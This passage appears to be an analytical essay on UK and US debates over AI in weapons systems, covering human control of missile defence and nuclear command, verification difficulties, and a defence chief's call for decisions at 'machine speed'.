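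Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a robotics specialist who had worked at the Ministry of Defence, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that hypersonic missiles arrive so fast that "there is no way of having a human in the loop". The defending system has to identify the missile and respond by itself. Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, agreed that people would have to exercise control beforehand, by setting the system's rules and deciding when to switch it on.

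Sedwill also distinguished between a single automated weapon and a whole command system that a government hands to an algorithm. He considered the command system "a qualitatively different thing". Given this distinction, one can accept Durrant-Whyte's point about missile defence without extending it to nuclear retaliation, where a state with a second-strike capability has time to let a person decide.

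A week later, James Johnson told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee about a bill in the US Congress that would deny funds for any automated nuclear launch without meaningful human control. Its supporters wanted to preserve human judgement and responsibility. Opponents said it would weaken deterrence and deprive a president of fast analysis when there might be 30 minutes' warning of a Russian land-based missile and 15 of one from a submarine. Johnson was persuaded by their other argument, that Russia and China would have less reason to bargain if America gave up the option in advance.

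The objection about fast analysis is weak against the American bill, which concerned launches and would not have stopped software from examining radar data. It is stronger against the Lords committee's proposal, because "command, control and communications" includes early warning. A complete ban would give up any chance that AI would expose a false alarm. Barring software from ordering a launch, and testing warning systems separately, would keep that chance. But this narrower rule protects less than it appears to, because a leader who sees only what the software has selected may be making the decision only in name.

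Verification is difficult under either rule. Johnson noted that inspectors can measure nuclear material, but AI is mostly software and keeps changing. Christopher King of the UN's disarmament office still thought an agreement was worth seeking. He said that even an unenforceable promise by all nuclear-armed states would reduce risk and build confidence, especially if it also banned interference with nuclear command networks.

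Peach did not speak when the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, but Lord Houghton, a committee member and Peach's predecessor as head of the armed forces, did (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Houghton called the need to preserve human agency perhaps the committee's most important finding, but urged ministers not to let "undue caution" slow progress. Lord Lisvane, the chairman, accepted that AI could improve early warning and protect networks from cyberattack. He still wanted the ban, because hackers could corrupt a system and officials could mistake its statistical guesses for facts. The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, asked other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment to "human political control" of nuclear weapons. That commitment concerns who makes the decision, so it leaves room for AI in the systems that inform it.

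The electronic warfare Peach warned about includes jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its operator. Another speaker, Earl Attlee, argued that a country fighting for survival would then have to let its drones find and attack targets alone or lose the use of them. Peach's answer to jamming was to trust junior commanders, which works when there is a person at the other end of the broken link. An uncrewed aircraft has only software on board, so the conditions Peach expects in future wars will push armed forces towards less human control.

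### Knighton's case for speed

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the current Chief of the Defence Staff, has gone much further on AI than Peach did. Knighton (2026), in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, said that existing models could accelerate military decisions "to machine speed". He announced a task force, free from some of the usual hiring and spending rules, to work on intelligence analysis, mapping of radio and radar signals, operational planning and drone swarms. He also said that today's headquarters are people enabled by technology, and that "we want them to be technology enabled by people."

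That nearly reverses Peach's order of priorities, but he and Knighton are closer on the pace of change. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Peach debates involving the Ministry of Defence during the 2024 Parliament* (2026) records an exchange about the navy on 13 April 2026, in which Peach asked whether Britain needed "to move even more quickly to adopt the new technology". He was not speaking about AI in particular. They differ mainly over what the technology is for, as Peach wants it to strengthen a larger force while Knighton wants it to reorganise how headquarters work.

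Knighton also said that humans, not machines, remain accountable for decisions, especially those about lethal force. Accountability is weaker than control, because an officer can be answerable for a strike he approved in five seconds from a list he had no time to check. Knighton promised human involvement suited to the context, but he did not say how much time a person must have, which becomes the central question once a headquarters works at machine speed. Lord Craig, another former defence chief, put the concern more directly when he told the Lords in June 2026 that jets had compressed geography and AI was now compressing decision-making (Langford, 2026, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns*).

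One of Knighton's examples matters for deterrence, although he did not discuss nuclear weapons. He said that Ukraine moved and hid its air defences in the days before the 2022 invasion, which helped stop Russia from gaining control of the air. Russia might have found and destroyed those defences with the kind of AI targeting tool that American forces have since used against Iran. If he is right, a defender can rely less on hiding a few valuable weapons and needs more of them, which is a better argument for mass than any Peach has given.
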